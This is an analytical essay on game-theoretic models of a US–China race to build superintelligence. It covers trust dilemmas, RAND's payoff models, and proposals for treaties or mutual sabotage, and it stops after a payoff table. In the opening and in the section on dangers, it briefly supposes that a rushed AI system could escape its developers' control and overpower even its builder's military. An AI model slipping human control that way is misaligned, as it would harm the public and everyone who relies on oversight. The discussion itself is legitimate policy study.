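# Trust and security dilemmas between states racing to build advanced AI

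## The games and terms behind the argument

States competing to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face a problem of trust. They may all be safer if they all slow down, but each may fear slowing down alone. They are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human mental work, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed people at nearly all of it. The first state to succeed may gain a large economic or military advantage. But a system built in a rush may escape its makers' control and harm everyone, including the state that built it. Here, "racing" means sacrificing safety work to develop AI faster and be first, and "restraint" means the opposite.

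At the end of 2026, the two states that matter most are the United States and China. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best downloadable Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the best publicly available American models on 3 December. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could differ. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about four months for downloadable models in general. As recently as April, US government testers had put the newest model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, about eight months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

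A small gap between the two countries doesn't show that either is cutting safety work to get ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence.

### Two governments that cannot see each other

Suppose two governments, A and B, can each order their AI companies to hold back their next large model until safety tests are finished. Each has to decide now and won't learn the other's decision for many months. Suppose also that a data centre looks the same from outside whether its chips are testing the old model or training a new one.

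If two governments can each race or hold back, there are four possible outcomes. Each government assigns every outcome a payoff, a number that reflects everything it cares about, including security, wealth and the chance of a catastrophe. Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters. R ("reward") is what a government gets if both hold back, and P ("punishment") is what it gets if both race. T ("temptation") is the payoff for racing while the rival holds back, and S ("sucker") is the payoff for holding back while the rival races.

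A government's best reply is the choice that gives it the higher payoff, given what the other government does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each is a best reply to the other. Neither government can gain by changing only its own choice, so the pair tends to last once reached, even if it is good for neither of them.

Real officials do sometimes reason like this. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), describes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author ranked three cases: Britain builds alone and gains a defensive advantage (T), Russia builds alone and gains an offensive one (S), or both build and the railways cancel out at some expense (P). He favoured building. Jervis noticed that the memorandum left out the case in which neither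 country builds (R), and without that case there is no argument for restraint.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S, and any numbers in that order will work. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is A's best choice either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

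Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied puzzles of this kind at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners deciding whether to confess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher seem to have thought of the game as a counterexample to the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games. The same entry points out that the argument works even if A knows only its own payoffs and has no opinion about B. Trust therefore cannot solve the problem, because a government that was certain of its rival's restraint would still race and receive the payoff T.

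Slantchev (2006), reviewing Andrew Kydd's book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, observed that scholars in the field have usually assumed that states are in this position. Scholars who think cooperation is possible then have to explain why a state would pass up the gain from exploiting the other.

### The trust dilemma

Now swap the 3 and the 4.

| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
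| **A shows restraint** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the trust dilemma, R > T, and R > P > S still holds. Game theorists more often call this game the stag hunt or the assurance game. The older name, stag hunt, comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them can run off after a hare.

A's best reply to restraint is now restraint, and its best reply to racing is racing. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both governments prefer mutual restraint. Neither is tempted to cheat, but they can still end up racing if either doubts that the other will hold back. Jervis listed reasons why a hunter might doubt companions who want the same deer: they may not understand the situation, they may lack self-control, or they may themselves doubt another member of the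 party. Voicing such doubts makes the problem worse, because the others then expect the doubter to leave and have more reason to leave first.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. The distinction matters because being able to see what the other side does resolves the first but not the second. Suppose A moves first and B can watch. In the trust dilemma, B answers restraint with restraint, and A, knowing this, holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, B races even if it sees A hold back, so A races too.

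### How much trust restraint takes

So far only the order of the payoffs has mattered. How sure A has to be of B also depends on the size of the payoffs.

Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will show restraint. A's expected payoff is the average of its two possible results, weighted by how likely each is:

- from restraint, pR + (1 − p)S
- from racing, pT + (1 − p)P

Restraint is at least as good as racing when pR + (1 − p)S ≥ pT + (1 − p)P. Gathering the terms gives p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S), and solving for p gives the lowest value at which restraint is A's best choice. This is the trust threshold, p\*:

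**p\* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))**

P − S is what A loses if it holds back and B races. R − T is what A loses if it races and B would have held back. The larger the loss from being exploited, compared with the loss from racing needlessly, the more trust A needs. (In the prisoner's dilemma R − T is negative, and no probability is high enough.)

With the numbers in the trust dilemma table, R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is 2 / (1 + 2), or 2/3. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B will hold back. Restraint is then worth 2.4 to A on average, and racing 2.6. So a government can prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, think its rival will probably hold back, and still do better by racing. At 70 per cent, restraint is slightly better, at 2.8 against 2.7. The hunters in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (Skyrms, 2004) need more confidence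 in each other. A hare is worth 3 whatever the others do, a shared deer 4 and a failed deer hunt nothing, so the threshold is 75 per cent.

The threshold is sensitive to the payoffs. If being exploited means subjection and S drops from 0 to −4, the threshold in the example rises from 2/3 to 6/7. If mutual racing is so dangerous that P drops from 2 to 0.5, the threshold falls to 1/3. Jervis thought the harm from being exploited was the main obstacle to cooperation between states. In his example, a hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat that day may well go after the hare, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions.

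Katzke and Futerman note that the threshold is always below certainty, so a state could cooperate on imperfect evidence. They add that the threshold falls as mutual restraint becomes more valuable compared with mutual racing. That is true if T and S do not change, but they might. If P and S both fall by 2, as if B's racing had become more dangerous to A whatever A did, the threshold remains 2/3 even though mutual racing is now much worse. The threshold falls only if A also expects to suffer from its own racing. If T falls by 2 as well, the threshold is 2/5.

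A government with no idea what its rival will do might treat the two possibilities as equally likely. It will then race if T + P > R + S, which is equivalent to a threshold above one half. In that case, game theorists call mutual racing the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning it is the safer choice even though both sides prefer the other equilibrium. In the example, T + P is 5 and R + S is 4, so mutual racing is risk-dominant.

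In a series of laboratory experiments that Skyrms describes, the most common choice in the first round was to hunt stag, even where hunting hare was safer. When play continued, groups that began with enough stag hunters nearly always ended up all hunting stag, while groups that began with too few switched to hare. This is some evidence that starting expectations matter more than caution, though no laboratory subject faces a payoff as bad as S is for a state that fears for its survival.

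### How one game becomes the other

The same rivalry can be a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, depending on what the payoffs include. If racing by either government creates a risk of disaster that lowers each one's payoff by 2, then every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma table falls by 2 except R, the payoff when neither races. T is now 2, P is 0 and S is −2, while R is still 3. The result is a trust dilemma with a threshold of 2/3.

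Repetition can have the same effect. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a 60 per cent chance of another round after each one. One type of player always defects. The other, a retaliator, cooperates until the partner defects and never cooperates again. Over the whole series, two retaliators average 5 each, and two constant defectors average 2.5 each. When a defector meets a retaliator, the defector averages 4.5 and the retaliator 1.5. This is again a trust dilemma, with the same threshold of 2/3, so repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. Cooperation also requires that there be a next round and that each side find out what the other did in the last one. An AI race may lack both conditions, and a state that expects the first ASI to decide the outcome permanently will not count on a next round.

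In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), the game depends on how bad a loss of control would be, how much the winner gains over the loser, how far apart the two states are, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build ASI. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe in the model. If states think a catastrophe would do little harm, the only stable outcome is that both race. If they expect more harm, the game can become a trust dilemma, and if they expect enough harm, each state pauses whatever the other does. The leader may also pause while the state behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. Mutual racing is most likely when the two are nearly level. It's hard to say whether a three-month gap counts as nearly level, since the gap in the model combines computing power, research progress and national income.

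### The security dilemma

The security dilemma explains why states fear each other. John Herz introduced the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups living side by side with no authority above them worry about attack and gather power to protect themselves. This makes their neighbours less secure, so the neighbours prepare for the worst, and no one ever feels safe enough to stop. Jervis defines the dilemma more narrowly, as a situation in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe.

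His example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that size could also raid any coast, cut off any country's trade and isolate its colonies, whatever the British intended. A government that speeds up its AI projects to avoid being at the mercy of a foreign superintelligence puts its rival in much the same position as the countries facing that fleet.

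The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma take the payoffs as given, while the security dilemma helps explain how they arise. When A builds up in self-defence, B sees a greater danger in holding back, so B's S falls and its threshold rises. B may also think A is less likely to show restraint, which lowers B's p. This can happen even if neither government wants conquest. The strength of the effect depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether outsiders can tell the two apart. An AI race can therefore be both a security dilemma and a trust dilemma.

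### Three things people call trust

Writers on this subject use "trust" for at least three things, and arguments go wrong when they slide from one to another.

Trust can mean a belief about the rival's aims. According to Wheeler (2008), Kydd counts a state as trusting if it believes the other side would rather cooperate than exploit its cooperation. In the notation used here, A believes that B's R is greater than B's T. Wheeler, following the philosopher Martin Hollis, objects that this isn't really trust, because trust requires people to be ready to give up a gain for themselves. That may be right about the word, but the threshold depends only on a probability, so it can be used without settling the question.

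That probability is a belief about what the rival will do next, which can differ from the belief about the rival's aims. A may be sure that B prefers mutual restraint but still expect B to race, because B has doubts about A. Or A may think B wants to exploit it but still expect restraint, because B is short of chips. *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*, published by E-International Relations, quotes the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak as saying that the real question about a counterpart was whether some agreement would leave both sides better off. In a trust dilemma such an agreement exists by definition, but each side still has to judge whether the other will keep it.

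Verification, or checking that another state is keeping an agreement, can make A more confident that B will show restraint without changing A's opinion of B's character. Katzke and Futerman distinguish it from a binding commitment, which changes the payoffs. Verification only makes cheating visible, so a state that cheats can expect the other side to race in return. Two governments that cannot check each other have to reach the threshold of confidence without verification.

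## The view that racing pays whatever the rival does

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a state has to race for superintelligence even if it is dangerous. The first state to have it, he argues, would gain the equivalent of billions of brilliant scientists and could do decades of military research in a few years. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a US-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find hidden submarines and tiny drones could disable missiles before launch. If AI starts to improve itself quickly, a lead of months might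 be enough.

He considers a safety treaty "fanciful" because a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see its value. Washington and Beijing would therefore become ready to discuss the danger at about the time each concluded that being a few months late could mean permanent inferiority. Either could then start a secret crash programme, and each would expect the other to think of this too.

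Aschenbrenner accepts that arms control can work. The nuclear cuts of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could overturn the balance by secretly building more. An agreement to have no warheads at all would be much less stable, because the first few a cheat built would matter enormously. He thinks a halt to superintelligence would be unstable for the same reason.

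Others object to restraint on different grounds. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The signatories wanted a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Castro (2025) argues in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* that such calls rest on speculation, and that a ban would halt scientific progress and weaken American security. If that is right, mutual restraint may be worth less than mutual racing (R < P), in which case there is no dilemma. Each state races and neither has cause to regret it, which game theorists call deadlock. Aschenbrenner's argument is harder for supporters of restraint to answer, because he accepts that the danger is real.

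A third argument is that rivals will go ahead anyway. The American Enterprise Institute's *Our AI Race with China* quotes Klon Kitchen as saying that China, Russia and North Korea "aren't waiting" for Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws. They extract what they can from other models and run their own programmes. Kitchen was writing about cyberattacks, but if the same is true of superintelligence, a state that holds back falls behind and gains nothing in return.

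### RAND's model of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a model for RAND that is simple enough to check this reasoning by hand. Two states each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a "baseline" pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. These correspond to restraint and racing. Exactly one of the two will build AGI. Four quantities determine the payoffs:

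- A is what the first state to build AGI receives.
- B is what the other state receives, from adopting the technology once it exists.
- x is the chance that a state which holds back will still be first if its rival races. It is less than one half.
- c is the shared cost, the harm that both states suffer if either of them races.

A and B now stand for payoffs rather than the two governments. If both states make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. The table gives one state's expected payoff in each case, first as a formula and then with A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3.

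| Outcome for the state | Expected payoff | c = 10 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back (R) | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| It races, the rival holds back (T) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 66 | 56 |
| It holds back, the rival races (S) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 34 | 24 |
| Both race (P) | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 40 |

Suppose the rival holds back. By racing, the state raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x. Being first instead of second is worth A − B, so the extra chance is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). Against that, racing brings on the shared cost c. Racing is therefore the better reply to restraint when

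**(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c**

Now suppose the rival races. Racing raises the state's chance of being first from x to 0.5, a gain worth the same as before. It adds no further cost, because the rival's racing has already brought on the shared cost c. So racing is the better reply however large c is.

With the numbers above, the gain from racing is 0.2 × 80, or 16. If c is 10, the gain is larger than the cost, so a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Both end up with 50 when they could have had 60, which is the prisoner's dilemma. If c is 20, a state that races against a restrained rival gets 56 instead of 60, so it does better to hold back too. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium alongside mutual racing, and the game is a trust dilemma (Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game). Each state would still have to be at least 80 per cent sure that the other will hold back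 for restraint to be worthwhile.

According to the RAND report, the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma if both judge the benefits of being first to be larger than the risks, and cooperation becomes possible if both judge the risks to be larger. The report doesn't estimate these benefits or risks, so despite its title, it doesn't show that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma.

### What one has to believe for racing to dominate

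In Aschenbrenner's picture, A − B is large and x is small. If coming second means subjection, B might be −100 (RAND takes B to be positive, but only the difference between A and B affects the condition). If breaking out is easy, x might be 0.1. The gain from racing is then 0.4 × 200, or 80, and a shared cost of 20 is no longer nearly enough to remove the temptation.

In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that coming second would be so bad. He argues that AGI will not give any state a reliable way to destroy a nuclear rival's weapons in a first strike, or a perfect defence against them. Such a complex attack would have to work without a realistic test, while the defender could use decoys, move its missiles at random and cut its control systems off from outside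 networks. Even a state with a huge economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. On this view, A − B is large in money but limited where survival is at stake. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders' beliefs matter more than whether Fearon is right, because a government that wrongly expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has as much reason to race, or to attack, as one that is right to expect it.

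The shared cost also depends on judgement. Suppose racing adds a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. On a scale where being first is worth 100, a state would have to count the catastrophe as a loss of more than 320 for c to exceed 16. If racing adds a 20 per cent chance, a loss of just over 80 is enough. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who support a ban, concede that a state might break a treaty if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They think such a state would have misunderstood the danger, but it would still act on its own estimate.

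Watching what states do can't show that they are in a prisoner's dilemma rather than a trust dilemma. Tan's *The Suicide Region* notes that the standard theory of investment under uncertainty predicts that investors will wait, yet the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. It explains this with a model of preemption, in which each side moves early for fear that the other will move first. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* uses the phrase "suicide region" for the situation in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first. That may well describe the two governments, but two states in a trust dilemma that had lost confidence in each other would behave in the same way, because c drops out of the comparison once a state expects its rival to race.

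One of the model's two important assumptions here is that c is the same whether one state races or both do. Abraham and colleagues note that the game would change if two racers caused more danger than one. If c is 10 when one state races and 30 when both do, P falls to 30, below S at 34, and the best reply to a racing rival is to hold back. The game is then chicken, in which each state wants to race while the other holds back.

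The other assumption is that restraint does not stop AGI. At the baseline pace one of the two states still builds it, and neither suffers any shared harm. The model therefore describes a choice between careful and careless development. It is of little use for judging a ban or a long pause. Both states would then also give up the benefits of AGI for years, so R would be lower than it is in the table.

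### Why punishing later may come too late

Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can turn it into a trust dilemma, as in Skyrms's example, but only while another round is likely. In this race, there are no more rounds once AGI arrives.

Abraham and colleagues model this by giving each round a fixed chance, h, of producing AGI. If AGI arrives, the states receive the payoffs already described. If it doesn't, they receive interim returns (the ordinary profits and other benefits of the AI they have so far) and play another round. In such a round, each state gets C if both hold back and D if both race, while a state that races alone gets F.

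First suppose that each state picks one policy and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Write G for the gain from racing, (0.5 − x)(A − B). Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if

**h(G − c) < (1 − h)(C − F)**

The left side is what a state expects to gain from racing if AGI arrives in a given round. The right side is what it expects to lose in interim returns if AGI doesn't arrive. With G = 16, c = 10 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI per round, the interim return from restraint has to be about 0.7 higher per round than the return from racing alone. At 50 per cent, it has to be 6 higher. If the interim returns are equal, the condition is the same as in the single-round game.

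A long wait for AGI helps cooperation only if careful development earns more than racing in the meantime. It may well earn less, since a company that releases its models sooner can take its competitors' customers. Suppose a state that races alone earns 1 more per round than it would under mutual restraint. Then even with c = 20, restraint is an equilibrium only if the chance of AGI per round is above 20 per cent. Below that, the states race for the ordinary profits, although neither would race for AGI itself.

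Now let the states respond to each other. Under a "grim trigger" both hold back until one of them races, and from then on both race for good. If interim returns are the same in every case, this sustains restraint when

**c > hG**

A state that cheats gains an advantage only if AGI arrives in the one round before its rival responds, which has probability h. But cheating is certain to bring on the shared cost, either in that round or in the mutual race that follows. With G = 16 and c = 10, the threat of a mutual race deters both states from cheating as long as h is below 62.5 per cent, even though the same numbers made racing dominant in a single round. The threat weakens gradually as AGI becomes more likely.

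Restraint can still collapse if the states earn more by racing in the rounds before AGI arrives. At a 10 per cent chance of AGI per round, they can expect nine more rounds without it. If mutual racing earns each state 1 more per round than mutual restraint, a state that cheats gains about 9 from the racing that was meant to punish it. That offsets most of the shared loss of 10, and restraint collapses. Abraham and colleagues find that patience can sustain cooperation when AGI is unlikely in any one round, but only if mutual restraint earns more per round than mutual racing.

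In this argument, a round is the time a state needs to notice that its rival is racing and to respond. If that takes a month, AGI is unlikely to arrive within a round. If a rival could hide its project for two years, h might be close to 1, and if it could hide the project until the end, the threat of punishment would not deter it. Abraham and colleagues similarly write that punishment can work only if states can detect cheating.

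Even so, the formula probably overstates how well punishment works. In the model, a cheat that has raced for one round goes back to an even chance as soon as its rival starts racing too. A real project would keep the chips and discoveries it had gained. The model also keeps h constant, whereas governments may increasingly expect AGI as it gets closer. A state that foresees a final stretch in which everyone races has less to lose by starting early. Aschenbrenner has a similar fear, that an agreement will look sound while superintelligence is far off and fail when it is near.

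### A game of sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also a RAND publication, begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Economic growth would be highest if both cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other.

Root then adds three complications: "wonder weapons" (destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might make possible), repetition of the game, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the situation less stable. Wonder weapons raise the stakes of falling behind, and a state that can strike first has reason to do so before its rival gets them. Root's result on repetition differs from RAND's earlier one, where more rounds could help. Whether repetition helps therefore depends on what the states can do to each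 other between rounds.

Cooperation becomes possible again in Root's last version, which includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems. In the earlier model, this means that the shared harm, c, grows with time. If c started at 10 and rose by 4 each round, it would exceed the gain of 16 after two rounds, and the prisoner's dilemma would turn into a trust dilemma. Root has in mind cooperation that supports nonproliferation, which is narrower than a mutual slowdown. Two rivals could pursue nonproliferation against third parties while still competing with each other.

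### A lead, a treaty or a threat

If racing really does pay whatever the rival does, reassurance is beside the point. Something has to change the payoffs.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to get far enough ahead that they can slow down without losing the race. He says that with a lead of about two years they could spend six months on safety at a critical moment and still be first, but that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. At the end of 2026, the public gap is about three months for downloadable Chinese models, so by his reckoning the lead is too small unless American laboratories are much further ahead in private. Under his plan, once it was clear that China could not win, the United States and its allies would offer it a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting limits. This offer would raise B, and so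 reduce China's reason to race, only if Beijing believed in advance that a victorious United States would keep its word.

A treaty with enforcement aims to reduce the temptation to race directly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose a coalition led by the US and China that would limit the scale of AI training and forbid dangerous research. They make verification central because the parties don't trust each other. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told a US House committee that America should outcompete China commercially and militarily. But Beall (2025) added that nobody can win a superintelligence race, only survive it, and that a deal might be possible with suitable verification.

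In the example with c = 10, a state gains 6 by racing against a restrained rival. A treaty removes the temptation if the expected penalty is more than 6. If inspectors have an even chance of catching a cheat, the actual penalty has to be more than 12. It also has to come before the cheat succeeds, since nobody may be able to penalise a state that already has superintelligence. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that traditional arms control can do this for AI. Civilian and military systems are often identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into economic and military secrets. They suggest instead that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards that make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI.

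States could threaten sabotage without a treaty, at least at first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that a major power would threaten to wreck a rival's project if the rival approached superintelligence. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

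Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat is real. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, so foreign spies can follow their work. The supply chains for advanced chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. A state could begin with covert interference, move to open cyberattacks and finally bomb buildings, and its rival could back down at any stage.

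Under such a regime each government relies on its own spies and saboteurs, so neither has to trust the other's good intentions. If racing brings a state a gain of 16 and a shared loss of 10, it stops being dominant once sabotage has more than a 37.5 per cent chance of cancelling the gain.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates two claims that *Superintelligence Strategy* combines. The descriptive claim is that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, because China would sabotage the attempt and Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The normative claim is that the safest route to superintelligence is for both countries to advance slowly under this threat, and that people should therefore try to bring this situation about. The descriptive claim could be true even if the normative one is false.

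### Can sabotage do the work of trust?

Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, because a state knows when someone has attacked it with nuclear weapons. For AI, Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", when AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is the last possible moment to respond, and that a state could approach it in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Developers also cannot predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and they often improve a model considerably after its main training.

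Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They add that a red line need not be precise. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. The example is weaker than it looks, because a rival gains little by taking down the grid in peacetime but a great deal by advancing AI research a little further, which every company at the frontier does daily.

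Hidden progress is a more serious difficulty. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular because a state can't credibly threaten to punish progress it can't see, and it can't see that progress without the inspections the threat is meant to win. It might threaten some other target to get inspections, but that comes closer to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal, and that states have little reason to accept inspection until something forces them to. Espionage could come first and agreed verification later. That sequence is possible, but its early stages depend on spies being right about a foreign laboratory's research.

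Even successful sabotage may not achieve enough. MIRI notes that developers can return to a saved copy of a damaged model, and that the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises it describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued at a slower pace. This resembles Root's equilibrium of mutual sabotage more than it resembles deterrence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state that stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. If so, the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop.

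Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. That state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it would have reason to avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it protected its project and refused to talk, others would learn something about its intentions. These benefits are real, but they don't create an equilibrium in which nobody races.

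If the threat of damage to its AI project does not deter a rival, a state has to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against Racing to AGI* that states would also have to threaten more if projects were well protected against hackers and saboteurs. Only missiles would remain, and deterrence that depends on missile strikes would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that a rival would see as a drastic escalation. They also say that the race itself creates the risk of war, and that a clear ladder of responses reduces that risk compared with striking without warning.

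The comparison with an unstructured race is fair if the descriptive claim is true and states would attack each other's projects anyway. If they would not, a doctrine of sabotage creates a new danger. The doctrine also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's advice to lock down American laboratories as fast as possible. A lead is of little use if China can steal it, but security that prevents theft also makes sabotage harder. A government that left its projects exposed for the sake of stability would be trusting its rival not to misuse the access.

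Some researchers propose making it less harmful to lose the race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States become more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A state that can withstand a rival's AGI loses less by being second, so its B is higher, and the rival gains less by being first. If B rose from 20 to 60 in RAND's model, the gain from racing would fall from 16 to 8, which is less than a shared cost of 10. A state could make much of that change alone, without having to inspect its rival or trust what it says.

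## The view that racing only pays if the rival races

In RAND's model, a large enough shared cost turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing should also accept that the shared cost is that large. They were answering a proposal for a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended such a programme in 2024.

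Their argument is an internal critique. They assume the premises behind racing, without trying to show whether those premises are true, and ask what else follows.

### The dangers that come with the prize

One premise is that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage over every state without it. This would require a sudden leap in progress, because rivals could match gradual progress or step in to stop it. ASI would also have to neutralise nuclear weapons, since the threat of retaliation would otherwise protect states that lost the race. The other premise is that governments understand this, act rationally and care above all about survival. Scholars of international relations call this view of states defensive realism.

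If both premises hold, an American ASI project threatens China's existence, whatever Washington intends. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, describes China as having to choose between permanent subordination and military action. Beijing might stop short of all-out nuclear war and try cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres and chip factories, hoping Washington would not escalate.

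According to *The Manhattan Trap*, a state could race without much risk of war in only three cases. The first is if its rivals hadn't grasped the significance of ASI, but then they wouldn't be racing and there would be no need to beat them. The second is if it hid its project, but the project would need huge amounts of power, chips and skilled people, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. The third is if its rivals expected to win, but they would expect that only if the race were so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

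Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of ASI in general. But a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the state that built it. The sudden leap that a decisive advantage requires would leave developers little time to adapt their methods of control, and the race would draw money and people away from that work.

If the United States won the race, its own democracy would be in danger too, even if it had raced to protect democracy from Chinese ASI. Whoever controlled the ASI, perhaps one company or agency, would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the army as over foreign states.

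In RAND's terms, war and loss of control add to the shared cost, c. Concentrated power harms only the winner's country, so it reduces A, the value of being first. Both changes make restraint more attractive, although leaders who expect to hold the concentrated power themselves may not mind it.

Some analysts doubt that speed is the main danger. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments are more likely to misjudge each other. If Kreps is right, mutual restraint has a drawback, because it prolongs that period. But Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that rapid development is leading to corner-cutting and could end in accidents, misuse or war.

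### What a state that wants only safety would do

Suppose a state cares only about survival and is sure that its rival will never build ASI. Building ASI would expose the state to the dangers just described without protecting it from any others, so R is greater than T even if those dangers are fairly small. If the state is instead sure that its rival will build ASI, holding back could leave it at the rival's mercy. The state is therefore better off racing only if its rival races, which makes the race a trust dilemma.

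This view depends on the premise about survival. A government that also wants dominance, or the wealth that ASI could bring, gains something by racing against a restrained rival. Restraint makes sense for such a government only if the danger outweighs that gain.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate their argument with a payoff table. Version 1 of the paper prints these numbers:

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
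|---|---|---|
| **State shows restraint** | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| **State races** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

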